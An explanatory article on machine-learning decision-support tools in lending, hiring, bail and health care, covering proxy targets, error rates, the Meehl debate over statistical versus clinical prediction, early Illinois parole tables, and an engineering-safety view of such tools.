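# Machine-learning tools in decisions about people: safety, harm and oversight

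## How machine-learning tools enter decisions about people

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation about a person to someone who makes or signs a decision. Lenders use such tools to assess loan applications, employers to sift CVs, courts to decide who waits for trial at home, hospitals to identify patients who may get worse, and welfare agencies to choose which families to investigate. The people making these decisions once relied mostly on experience and instinct. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which a computer learns from past cases how recorded facts about people relate to a later outcome, then applies that pattern to new cases.

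### From the form to the outcome

When a woman applies to a bank for a €5,000 loan, for example, she fills in a form with her income, rent, job and existing debts. The bank adds information from a credit bureau, such as missed payments. It already has the same facts about thousands of earlier borrowers, along with how each loan turned out. It has no outcomes for the people it refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

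Someone then had to choose a target, the recorded outcome that the tool learns to predict. What the bank cares about is loose, roughly whether a person is good for the money. What it has on file is narrower, for example whether a borrower fell three months behind within two years. A target that stands in for the thing the decision-maker cares about is a proxy. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list the wish and the target side by side for eight real tools, including these five:

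| Tool | What the user wants to know | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Pretrial risk | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or how high to set bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or multiple referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
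| HireVue (hiring) | Job performance | Job success after joining a firm | Whether to hire or interview someone |
| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical risk | Health-care costs | Whether to put a patient in a programme for high-risk cases |

The target is closer to what the tool's user wants to know in some rows than in others. Repayment is close to what a lender wants to know. Health-care costs are much further from medical need, because a sick person who cannot get to a doctor incurs very little cost.

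With records and target in hand, the developers train the tool. Write $x_i$ for the facts about past borrower $i$, and $y_i$ for what happened (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Training searches through a large family of possible rules $h$ for the one with the smallest average error over the $m$ past borrowers, which Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, write as

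$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $L$, the loss, measures how far a prediction was from the truth, for instance as the squared difference. The loss usually includes only prediction error, so it leaves out any harm a refusal would do to the applicant.

The finished rule turns the woman's facts into a score, say a 27% chance of default. The bank has also set a threshold, the score above which it flags an applicant. Suppose a default costs the bank €4,000 on average and a good loan earns it €1,000. Lending to someone with default probability $p$ is then profitable if $1000(1-p) > 4000p$, which means $p$ must be below 20%. The woman's score is above 20%, so a recommendation to decline appears on a loan officer's screen. The officer looks at it, and perhaps at the form, then confirms. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate or goes without. The bank records the refusal and never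 finds out whether she would have repaid the loan.

### Advice, ranking, and decisions that are automatic in practice

How much the officer's confirmation matters varies a lot between organisations. In some, the score is advice, and a person with time and authority reads it along with the rest of the file and sometimes decides against it. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's large banks, held workshops with 13 of them between May and August 2025. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports the banks' own account, in which AI credit scores support human decisions except for small retail loans. Decisions on those loans are "sometimes" automated according to one page and "often" automated according to another. Banks also interpret "human in the loop" differently, and at some of them the human only explained the credit decision to customers who asked.

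Ranking is harder to classify. A recruiter with 400 applications and time to read 20 may read those 20 carefully and overrule the software's order among them. But the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 380 applicants, whose CVs nobody opened, even if the employer doesn't call it a decision.

Some tools are described as supporting a decision but in practice make it. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined hiring software and published its findings in March 2026. According to a summary in Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), most employers told the ICO that they used automated tools only to support decisions, but the evidence showed that many tools made decisions without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate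 recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", which require extra safeguards under UK law. The evidence came from just over 30 employers, so it cannot give a rate for the whole labour market. It does give a reason to distrust employers' own descriptions of how they use these tools. Wrong descriptions matter because an employer who believes that its staff make the decisions will not put in the safeguards.

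Some vendors, by contrast, advertise how little their tools rely on people. Wang and colleagues collected such claims from sales material. Upstart said that over 75% of its loan decisions were fully automated, and the makers of Velogica, a life-insurance tool, said that human underwriters handled less than 5% of applications.

### Points tables, trained classifiers and language models

The oldest kind of tool is a points table, which gives each of perhaps ten facts a fixed number of points (so many for a missed payment, so many for each year in the same job) and adds them up. An applicant who has the table can redo the sum by hand and see which fact led to a rejection. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability, is almost as easy to read. Regulators have not settled whether it counts as AI, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh,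 Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that its status under the EU's AI Act remains unclear. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB has proposed that such models should generally not count as high-risk AI because they are transparent and banks have long used them.

A modern trained classifier can combine hundreds of facts, and the effect of one can depend on the others, so a short job history may count against a 45-year-old but hardly at all against a 22-year-old. Singh and colleagues report that the banks in the workshops mainly used models built from decision trees for credit scoring. A single decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow, but developers often combine hundreds of trees, and nobody can follow the result by eye. The bank can instead run explainability software, which estimates how much each fact raised or lowered a given score. Most of the workshop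 banks told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, while some could identify the main risk factors but not explain the detailed process.

Varshney and Alemzadeh object to such explanations because an interpretation added afterwards "is not the decision rule that is actually used". It is a simpler model of the original, and it may be wrong in the unusual cases where someone needs it. Pedro Machado, who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, applies a more practical test in *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026). The people who decide must understand what drives the output, and risk managers and auditors must be able to challenge it. Machado argues that a bank does not control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms that matter for the decision.

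Unlike both older kinds of tool, language models that read CVs or case notes take in all of the free text, including the applicant's name, hobbies and phrasing as well as the qualifications. An employer who uses a general-purpose model without adapting it also skips most of the path described above. The employer simply instructs the model to pick the better candidate, without supplying a file of the firm's past hires or choosing a target. The model will generate a readable paragraph of reasons on request, but those reasons may not match the computation that produced the choice.

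Outsiders can at least test whether such a model picks the right CV. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 186 real job advertisements, split each into required and preferred qualifications, and had language models write a CV that met exactly the requirements. They then made a weaker version by deleting some required qualifications and a stronger one by adding some preferred ones. The right answer in every pair is known because one candidate has everything the other has and more. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, chose the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs. Larger and newer models generally did better, so current ones may well do better still.

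The 96% offers limited reassurance because the questions were designed to be easy. Real shortlists include many candidates who are each stronger in different areas. The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates and allowed them to decline to choose. Declining was the correct response, but the models did not reliably do so. Many hiring systems do not offer that option, so the software must put someone first.

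### How far use has spread

Most EU banks use AI, but far fewer use it for credit scoring. The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI, but that figure covers everything from fraud alerts to meeting minutes. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used AI for credit scoring, and the ECB puts those ten at about 67% of the large banks that report such a use in live operation. That implies about 15 banks, or roughly one in seven of the 110 large banks that reported data for 2024. Statistical credit scoring is surely more common than that, because a bank may not report a logistic regression as AI. None of the workshop banks used generative AI, the kind that produces text, to score borrowers.

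In 2024, 71% of US hospitals answering a national survey said they had predictive AI working inside their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier. More than nine in ten of these used it to predict how inpatients would fare. The share using predictive AI was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals were already using generative AI in their electronic health records and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year.

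The figures for employment are the least reliable. Castleman and colleagues repeat a figure of roughly 90% of employers using AI tools to filter and rank applicants, but qualify it with "allegedly". An OECD employer survey found that 90% of US firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average for the European countries surveyed was 79%, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the OECD's trade-union advisory body, TUAC. These tools are used on existing employees, not applicants, and many involve no AI.

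### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and 200 of them would default if they got one. The base rate, the share of people for whom the predicted outcome occurs, is 20%. A machine-learning tool flags 200 applicants, and the bank refuses them all.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

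This table gives three measures, each calculated as a share of a different group. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome (120 of 200, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags (80 of 800, or 10%). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag (80 of 200, or 40%). A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool wrongly flags only 10% of good customers, even though 40% of the people it turns away would have paid.

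Accuracy, the share of all cases the tool gets right, is 84% here. That is only four percentage points better than the 80% a bank would get by approving everybody.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If a lender uses the same tool, with the same two error rates, in a town where only 50 people in 1,000 would default, it flags 30 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. Precision drops to 24%, so about three in four of the people refused would have repaid.

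Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter bank catches more defaulters but also refuses more good customers. To compare tools without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, which is the chance that a tool scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1. If the loan tool only flagged applicants instead of scoring them, and a coin toss settled ties, its AUC would be 0.75.

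The two errors harm different people. A false positive harms the 80 good applicants who are refused, because they lose both the loan and the chance to show that the score was wrong. The bank loses only a little interest and does not notice. The 80 missed defaulters cause the bank substantial losses, which it does see, and are left with a debt they cannot pay and a damaged credit record. In a bail hearing, a false positive keeps someone in jail who would have returned to court, and a false negative may mean a new victim. In a hospital programme for high-risk patients, the flag brings help, so the main concern is the patients the tool misses.

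### Why a wrong score can be a safety matter

Varshney and Alemzadeh extend the word "safety" from its usual subjects, such as bridges and aircraft, to any system whose unwanted outcomes harm people severely enough. They name parole, medical treatment and loan approval as examples of decisions to examine for safety. A wrong score in the settings above can do far more harm than a bad film recommendation. It can deprive someone of months of liberty, a treatment, a livelihood or the custody of a child, and the loss may be hard to reverse even if the mistake is discovered.

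People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. A tradition in psychology dating back to Paul Meehl in the 1950s holds that fixed statistical rules should replace experts' gut judgement, because its errors are worse and harder to see. Engineers such as Varshney and Alemzadeh treat the tools as components that can fail and should be made safe with the methods used for boilers and trains. Civil-liberties groups and many lawmakers want a person to decide and those affected to have enforceable rights. In *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, calls for due process and meaningful transparency. Wang and colleagues reject the premise, mostly shared by the other three views, that predicting people's futures is a legitimate way to decide about them. They argue that it is illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

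## The case for replacing gut judgement with statistical rules

Meehl's followers want to use a statistical rule, a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a person into a prediction based on how similar past cases turned out. In most cases they want that prediction to stand even when an expert disagrees, not just to be a score the expert may consult. Their evidence goes back to a parole scandal in Illinois.

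### Burgess's parole table

In 1926 escaping prisoners killed a deputy warden in Illinois. Police who searched the office found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The governor then appointed a commission of outside experts, as Stevenson and Cox (2026) recount in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. One of them, the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, examined the records of 3,000 men paroled from three prisons to see how those who kept to their parole differed from those who broke it.

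Burgess used 21 factors, such as the type of offence, the man's age and his work record. On each factor a man scored one point if he belonged to a category that violated parole less often than average, and nothing otherwise. Burgess then simply added up the points. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the resulting table for 1,000 of the men, from which the counts of violators below follow:

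| Points | Men | Violated parole | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76.0% |

Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. The one violation in the top group was minor. Parole violations include more than new crimes.

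Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht gives the results for two of them in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025):

| | Right about men expected to succeed | Right about men expected to violate |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
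| Burgess's count (ten or more points means success) | 86% | 51% |

On each measure the count did at least as well as the better psychiatrist. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the study slightly differently. They report three psychiatrists, who were slightly better than the count at predicting successes and far worse at predicting violators. Burgess also had some advantage because he had set the points using the same men's outcomes, but Grove and Meehl consider it negligible in so large a sample.

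The psychiatrists were easy to beat, though. If the parole board had predicted success for everyone with ten or more points and failure for everyone else, it would have been correct for 722 of the 1,000 men. Predicting success for all of them would have been correct for 715. The count was far better for ranking men by risk than for predicting whether each man would succeed or fail, and later tables had the same weakness. Schuessler reports that 22 published parole tables reduced errors by an average of only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everybody.

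Illinois began using such tables in 1933. The parole board still decided each case, considering the man's probability of violating parole alongside a psychiatrist's report, his criminal history and a hearing with him. Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, warned against using the figure "too mechanically". The argument for replacing judgement with statistical rules came from psychology.

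### Meehl's question and its conditions

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) whether clinical judgement or a statistical rule predicts more accurately on average over many cases. He used "clinical judgement" to mean a prediction that a human expert makes in their head, without a fixed procedure. Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a small set of possible answers, such as whether a man will violate parole, and required the expert and the rule to use the same information. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

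People can supply the information that a statistical rule uses, since the dispute is only about whether a person or a rule should combine it. A scale that Wittman published in 1941 predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, some of them highly subjective psychiatric impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale's predictions were correct for roughly 81% of 343 patients, compared with roughly 45% for the psychiatric staff's predictions.

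An institution that uses both statistical rules and human judgement still has to choose between them when they disagree. Grove and Meehl make this point in reply to the many clinicians who said there was nothing to argue about because they used both. In their example, an equation predicts that a dental-school applicant called Jones will do well, while the dean's committee predicts from the same file that Jones will do badly. The school must either admit or reject Jones, so it needs to know which method is right more often.

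Others objected that statistics describe groups and cannot be applied to a particular person. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not have an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes at work in his own life make it certain either that he will or that he won't. Recht counters with an argument from Bradford Hill, an early advocate of randomised trials in medicine, that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience is worthless too, because it consists of other patients. Grove and Meehl ask readers to imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and offers a choice of two six-chamber revolvers, one with five bullets and one with a single bullet. The prisoner will either live or die, but the choice of revolver still matters.

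A frequency can guide a single decision even though it does not settle how that case will end. Choosing which frequency to use is harder. An insurer estimating the chance that a 75-year-old man will die this year gets one figure from his age and sex, a higher one after adding his heart-valve disease, and a lower one after adding his daily five-mile walk. Grove and Meehl accept that each figure is correct for its own group and that there is no sharp rule for when to stop adding details.

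### What the pooled studies found

By 1954, about 20 studies had compared statistical prediction with human judgement, and Grove and Meehl say that the statistical method did at least as well in every one. In a typical study, from 1943, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades using each student's aptitude score, school record, further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

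Grove and Meehl also summarise a much larger meta-analysis, which pools the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as more accurate if its lead was about as large as the difference between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were roughly tied in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in eight. Those eight had no subject or type of expert in common. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and years of training made little difference to how they compared with the formulas.

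*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full version published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, puts the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10%. The mechanical method clearly won in 33% to 47% of comparisons, depending on the analysis. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 48 predictions and found similar results. According to Recht's summary, 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians.

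Statistical rules are rarely less accurate than human judgement, but in about half of comparisons they aren't clearly more accurate either. Grove and Meehl count these ties in favour of the rule because it usually costs less. Meehl once estimated that deciding about a patient in a case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Comparisons of accuracy can also hide differences in caution. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to the threshold each uses for calling someone ill. Which does better therefore depends on how much each kind of error harms the patient. This weakens the case for rules in diagnosis, because rules and doctors may simply be striking different balances between missed illnesses and false alarms.

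### Why crude formulas do so well

Burgess gave every factor the same weight, which turned out to make little difference, even though a long criminal record surely matters more than some of the other factors. George Vold, a former student of Burgess, scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general point famous in 1979, and Grove and Meehl cite him among many others for the finding that equal weights, and even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well.

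A small example shows why. Take three facts measured on the same scale and unrelated to each other, whose correct weights are 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between the correctly weighted sum and a plain sum is

$$\frac{1+2+3}{\sqrt{3\,(1^2+2^2+3^2)}} = \frac{6}{\sqrt{42}} \approx 0.93$$

If the facts tend to go together, as a steady job and a clean record do, the agreement is even closer (0.98 when each pair has a correlation of 0.5). The most important steps are choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts are often good at both. Fitted weights still help a little, and formulas that used them did best in the meta-analysis.

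If the weights hardly matter, experts' poor sense of them can't be the only reason that formulas predict better than experts do. Inconsistency explains much of the rest. A formula always gives the same answer for the same file, whereas two experts often disagree, and one expert may judge the same file differently a month later. Psychologists have tested how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy by fitting a formula to an expert's past judgements and comparing its predictions with the expert's. The formula often predicts better because it applies the expert's policy consistently.

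Knowing people personally did not make gut judgement reliable. In the 1930s Ferris Laune, the first actuary in the Illinois prisons, asked inmates for their hunches about which of 150 fellow prisoners would succeed on parole. Schuessler reports that the inmates agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.62. When researchers later checked 110 of the men, the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's method. Neither did much better than predicting the same outcome for everyone.

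### Why an average favours the rule

Recht argues that Meehl's result is close to a mathematical necessity. Sort people into groups with identical records. Let $n_x$ be the number of people with record $x$, out of $N$ in total, and let $q_x$ be the share of them who succeed. Because the record is all the forecaster has, everyone with record $x$ must get the same prediction $p(x)$. Let $S(p,y)$ be the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure). The average penalty is then

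$$\sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

Each bracket involves only one group, so the forecaster can minimise them one at a time. The best prediction for a group therefore depends only on its success rate and the chosen penalty. If the penalty is the squared error $(p-y)^2$, the bracket becomes $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero at $p=q$, so the best prediction is the group's own success rate.

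Suppose ten people have identical records and seven succeed. Predicting 0.7 for everyone gives a squared error of 0.09 for each person who succeeds and 0.49 for each who fails, for a mean of 0.21. Now suppose an expert, with nothing in the records to tell them apart, picks seven as certain successes and three as certain failures. On average, 2.1 of the seven will fail and 2.1 of the three will succeed. Each of these 4.2 mistakes has a squared error of 1, so the expected mean squared error is 0.42, twice as high.

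Inconsistency increases error here too. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and an expert says 0.5 on half the days and 0.9 on the other half. The expert is right on average, but the expected squared error is 0.25 on both kinds of day, compared with 0.21 for saying 0.7 every time.

The derivation establishes that some statistical rule is unbeatable on the same information, but not that anyone has found it. With 21 yes-or-no factors there are more than two million possible records, so most of Burgess's 3,000 men could have been alone in their groups. Any usable formula has to simplify, and it can do so badly. Recht mentions that a formula can go wrong because it uses too few facts, too many facts or uninformative ones, or because data are missing. The comparative studies are therefore still needed. They indicate that the formulas people actually build usually match or beat experts, even though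 they fall short of the ideal.

### The broken leg

An expert can do better than a statistical rule by knowing something that isn't in the record. Meehl himself gave an example in which an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but someone then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Meehl agreed that anyone should overrule the equation in that case.

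His reply concerns how often experts are right when they overrule formulas in ordinary work. Suppose an expert and an equation each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 800. They do equally well on those, and in each of the other 200 cases exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right in 120 of those, the expert finishes 40 correct predictions ahead. But the studies almost never find experts clearly ahead, so when experts depart from the formula they are usually right no more than half the time, even if they vividly remember the times they were right.

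Grove and Meehl explain why the cinema example is misleading. A hip cast is easy to see, and everyone knows it keeps people at home. But a parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner may be wrong both about the change and about whether such changes prevent parole violations.

Grove and Meehl concede a gap in the argument. Many disagreements between expert and formula come from bad weighting or inconsistency rather than special facts about the case. Overruling the formula because of a genuine special fact might help, even if the errors in these other disagreements outweigh the benefit. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should overrule a formula only on rare, clear-cut grounds. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this, though researchers have since examined what people do when they override real scores.

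Meehl ends his book by claiming that "always the actuary will have the final word". He argued that when an expert feels surer than usual, someone should count how often such feelings prove correct. If the expert still does worse than the statistical table, the feeling deserves no weight.

### Biased rules and biased people

Supporters also argue that rules make prejudice easier to deal with. By Recht's account, Burgess hoped a formula would make parole fairer and less political. More recently, economists who studied bail decisions in New York have argued that machine learning could improve on judges. A common argument today is that a biased algorithm is easier to inspect and fix than a biased person.

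Prejudice is easier to detect and correct in a statistical rule than in a parole officer. An officer's past decisions concern different people in different circumstances, which makes the effect of prejudice hard to isolate, and the officer may sincerely give reasons that aren't the real ones. With a rule, an investigator can submit the same file twice with one fact changed, or run thousands of old cases through it in an afternoon. If the rule treats one group worse without justification, its owner can remove a factor or change the outcome it predicts, and the change applies to every later case. Retraining several hundred officers takes much longer, and it is hard to tell whether it worked.

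The evidence from Illinois for this argument is mixed. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society, and Stevenson and Cox show that the factors he considered included race or nationality and "social types" such as the hobo and the ne'er-do-well. In 1931 Clark Tibbitts, who had assisted Burgess, published a table for the prison at Pontiac that gave men a "black mark" for being Black. Anyone who read the table could see this without a statistical investigation. But Tibbitts also gave black marks for coming from or returning to a Black community, so deleting the line about race would have left much of the bias in place. Stevenson and Cox note that Burgess's prediction method stayed unchanged at Pontiac into the 1950s.

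The advantage seems to depend on how far outsiders can examine the rule and whether someone with the power to change it wants to. A vendor's secret model built from hundreds of decision trees offers less of this advantage than a points table from 1931 did.

### Recht's reservations

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but calls the contest "rigged". Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by an average, the best method has to be a statistical one. Recht calls this metrical determinism. But judging by an average is itself a choice. A doctor or a judge may consider benefits that no one recorded as an outcome, and the person in front of them cares more about this decision than about the success rate over a thousand cases.

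*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that researchers usually treat prediction as an end in itself, when its purpose is to help choose a treatment. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) acknowledges that statistical predictions have been more accurate than clinical ones, but argues that this alone does not show patients would do better if doctors followed guidelines.

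A more practical worry is that rules go out of date. In 1938 actuaries in Illinois continued Burgess's work with a new table, based on men paroled between 1925 and 1935. Schuessler describes a check on 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940, whose violation rates were about 13% lower on average than the table had predicted for men with the same scores. Lloyd Ohlin's later study of 8,013 parolees also found the table out of date. Because the table overstated the risk, a board that trusted it would have refused parole to some men who had become acceptable risks. Ohlin found a way to correct the table each year using the violations of men in their first year on parole.

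Experts' intuitions can go out of date, as formulas can, and Grove and Meehl point out that checking a formula takes little more than a clerk to count its hits and misses. Someone still has to do the checking, though, and Recht says that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

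Recht also expects people who defer to software all day to lose the skill of judging for themselves, and to become complacent because following rules is dull. Recht bases this on work by the psychologist Gary Klein and gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it is large, outdated rules are more dangerous, because fewer of the people using them would be able to notice that the predictions had stopped making sense.

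## The case for treating the tools as a problem of engineering safety

The 1938 Illinois parole table overstated the risk for men paroled in 1939 and 1940, who broke parole less often than earlier parolees with the same scores. An engineer would call that a foreseeable failure. Bridges and boilers also meet conditions that their designers did not allow for, and engineers have long-established ways of protecting people when that happens. Varshney argued in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) that machine-learning tools need the same safeguards, and developed the argument in a later paper with Alemzadeh.

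### Risk, uncertainty and harm

Both papers borrow a definition of safety from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who study engineering. They define safety as reducing both the risk of harmful outcomes and the epistemic uncertainty about them. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its effect on people passes some threshold of severity.

Risk is the expected cost of outcomes when their probabilities are known. If a tool wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten, and each refusal costs the applicant €2,000, the risk to a good applicant is €200. Epistemic uncertainty arises when missing knowledge leaves the probabilities unknown or only partly known. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, compares a bet at the roulette table, where the odds are known, with a choice between two dinner parties, where they aren't. Hansson thinks nearly all real decisions resemble the choice between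 dinner parties, although people often simplify them by treating an estimate as a known probability.

Hansson defends the distinction with the example of an imaginary ship whose calculated chance of sinking is so small that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson says a good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and it is hard to see how that possibility could be included in the calculation itself. Some decision theorists reply that the chance of a wrong calculation is just one more probability. Varshney and Alemzadeh mention this view but keep the distinction.

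In practice the reply doesn't help the shipbuilder much, because there is very little to base that extra probability on. But Hansson's argument has a weakness too. Any calculation may be wrong, so the argument supports some protection in every case but doesn't show how much to provide.

Varshney divides uses of machine learning into two types. Type A uses support consequential decisions about people, such as diagnosis, sentencing and lending. Type B uses are low-stakes and large-scale, such as choosing which news story a website shows first. Type B developers can train on billions of clicks and test on millions more, so they have little epistemic uncertainty. Type A developers often have only a few thousand records, and they may not know whether the people in those records resemble the people the tool will assess.

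### What an average leaves out

Ideally, training would find the rule $h$ with the smallest true risk,

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(h(X),Y)\big],$$

which is the average loss over the whole population that the tool will be used on. Here $X$ stands for the facts about a randomly chosen person and $Y$ for that person's outcome. Nobody can calculate this average, because nobody has everyone's outcomes. Developers therefore minimise the average loss over $m$ past cases instead, as the bank did with its earlier borrowers.

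This is empirical risk minimization, the principle behind most modern machine learning. It works because the average over past cases approaches the true risk as $m$ grows, provided the past cases are random draws from the population the tool will be used on. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that the method reduces risk very effectively, but object that it does not address epistemic uncertainty.

The past cases may come from a different population than the people the tool is now used on. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease perform poorly on data from other hospitals or devices. A developer who knows how the new population differs can partly correct for it, for example by giving more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new people, but developers often don't know how it differs.

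Even data drawn from the right population include few or no examples of rare kinds of people. The tool still scores them, but the scores depend on assumptions built into the model, such as that risk rises in a straight line with debt. Few if any past outcomes exist for similar people to test those assumptions.

A low average error rate is also a poor guide to results when the tool makes few decisions. Suppose a diagnostic model errs for 5% of patients on average. Over 20,000 patients, its error rate will almost certainly be between 4.5% and 5.5%. A small clinic that uses it on 20 patients has about a 7.5% chance of at least three wrong diagnoses, a rate of 15% or more, even though the model has no fault specific to that clinic.

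The fourth objection is that the loss $L$ measures only prediction error, so it penalizes the same mistake equally whoever suffers it. The harm can vary greatly between people. A wrongly refused loan may be a nuisance to an applicant with savings and a disaster to one without. To reflect this, the loss would also have to depend on $x$, the facts about the person, and someone would have to decide how much harm a mistake does to different people.

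### Removing the hazard: the IBM resignations

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the engineering literature into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Varshney and Alemzadeh look for a machine-learning version of each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, such as by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern in the training data that won't hold in future or that leads to harmful decisions. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest leaving out facts that don't cause the outcome and using models that people can read, so they can spot and delete such patterns.

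Varshney had worked on a project at IBM that needed both. The company wanted to predict which employees would resign in the next six months, so that managers could offer some of them more money to stay. The team trained a model on personnel and pay records, using people who had resigned as examples of leavers and current employees as examples of stayers. This mislabelled some current employees who would soon leave. An employee who was going to resign in March was still on the payroll in January, so the model learned from her record that people like her stay.

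Another problem came from companies that IBM had bought. Some of their employees had contracts requiring them to stay for a fixed period after the acquisition. Facts connected with these contracts predicted resignations well in the past data, but the pattern would not continue. Using it would still have improved the model's score on an accuracy test with the same records. The team noticed the problem because it had insisted on a readable model, a decision tree converted into a list of if-then rules, and could see that some of the rules were odd.

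The file also included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. Nobody else in the data was similar, so any prediction about this employee depended on the model's assumptions. The team had a person inspect such cases.

Causes mattered because IBM planned to act on the predictions, and a pay rise only helps if pay is part of the reason someone leaves. A fact can identify employees who are likely to leave without being a reason they leave. Choosing causal facts is much harder than reading rules, because personnel records show who left but not which of them would have stayed for a higher salary.

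According to SHRM's *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, IBM later built an attrition tool with its Watson technology, and Ginni Rometty, then its chief executive, said the tool could predict with 95% accuracy who was likely to leave within six months. But if 5% of employees leave in that time, predicting that nobody will leave is just as accurate.

### Whether readable models predict less well

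Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that readable models may lose some accuracy on standard tests, but argue that the loss is worth it. Others dispute that the loss is large. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose question about what Varshney meant by "safety" helped prompt the 2016 paper, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model rather than rely on an explanation of an opaque one.

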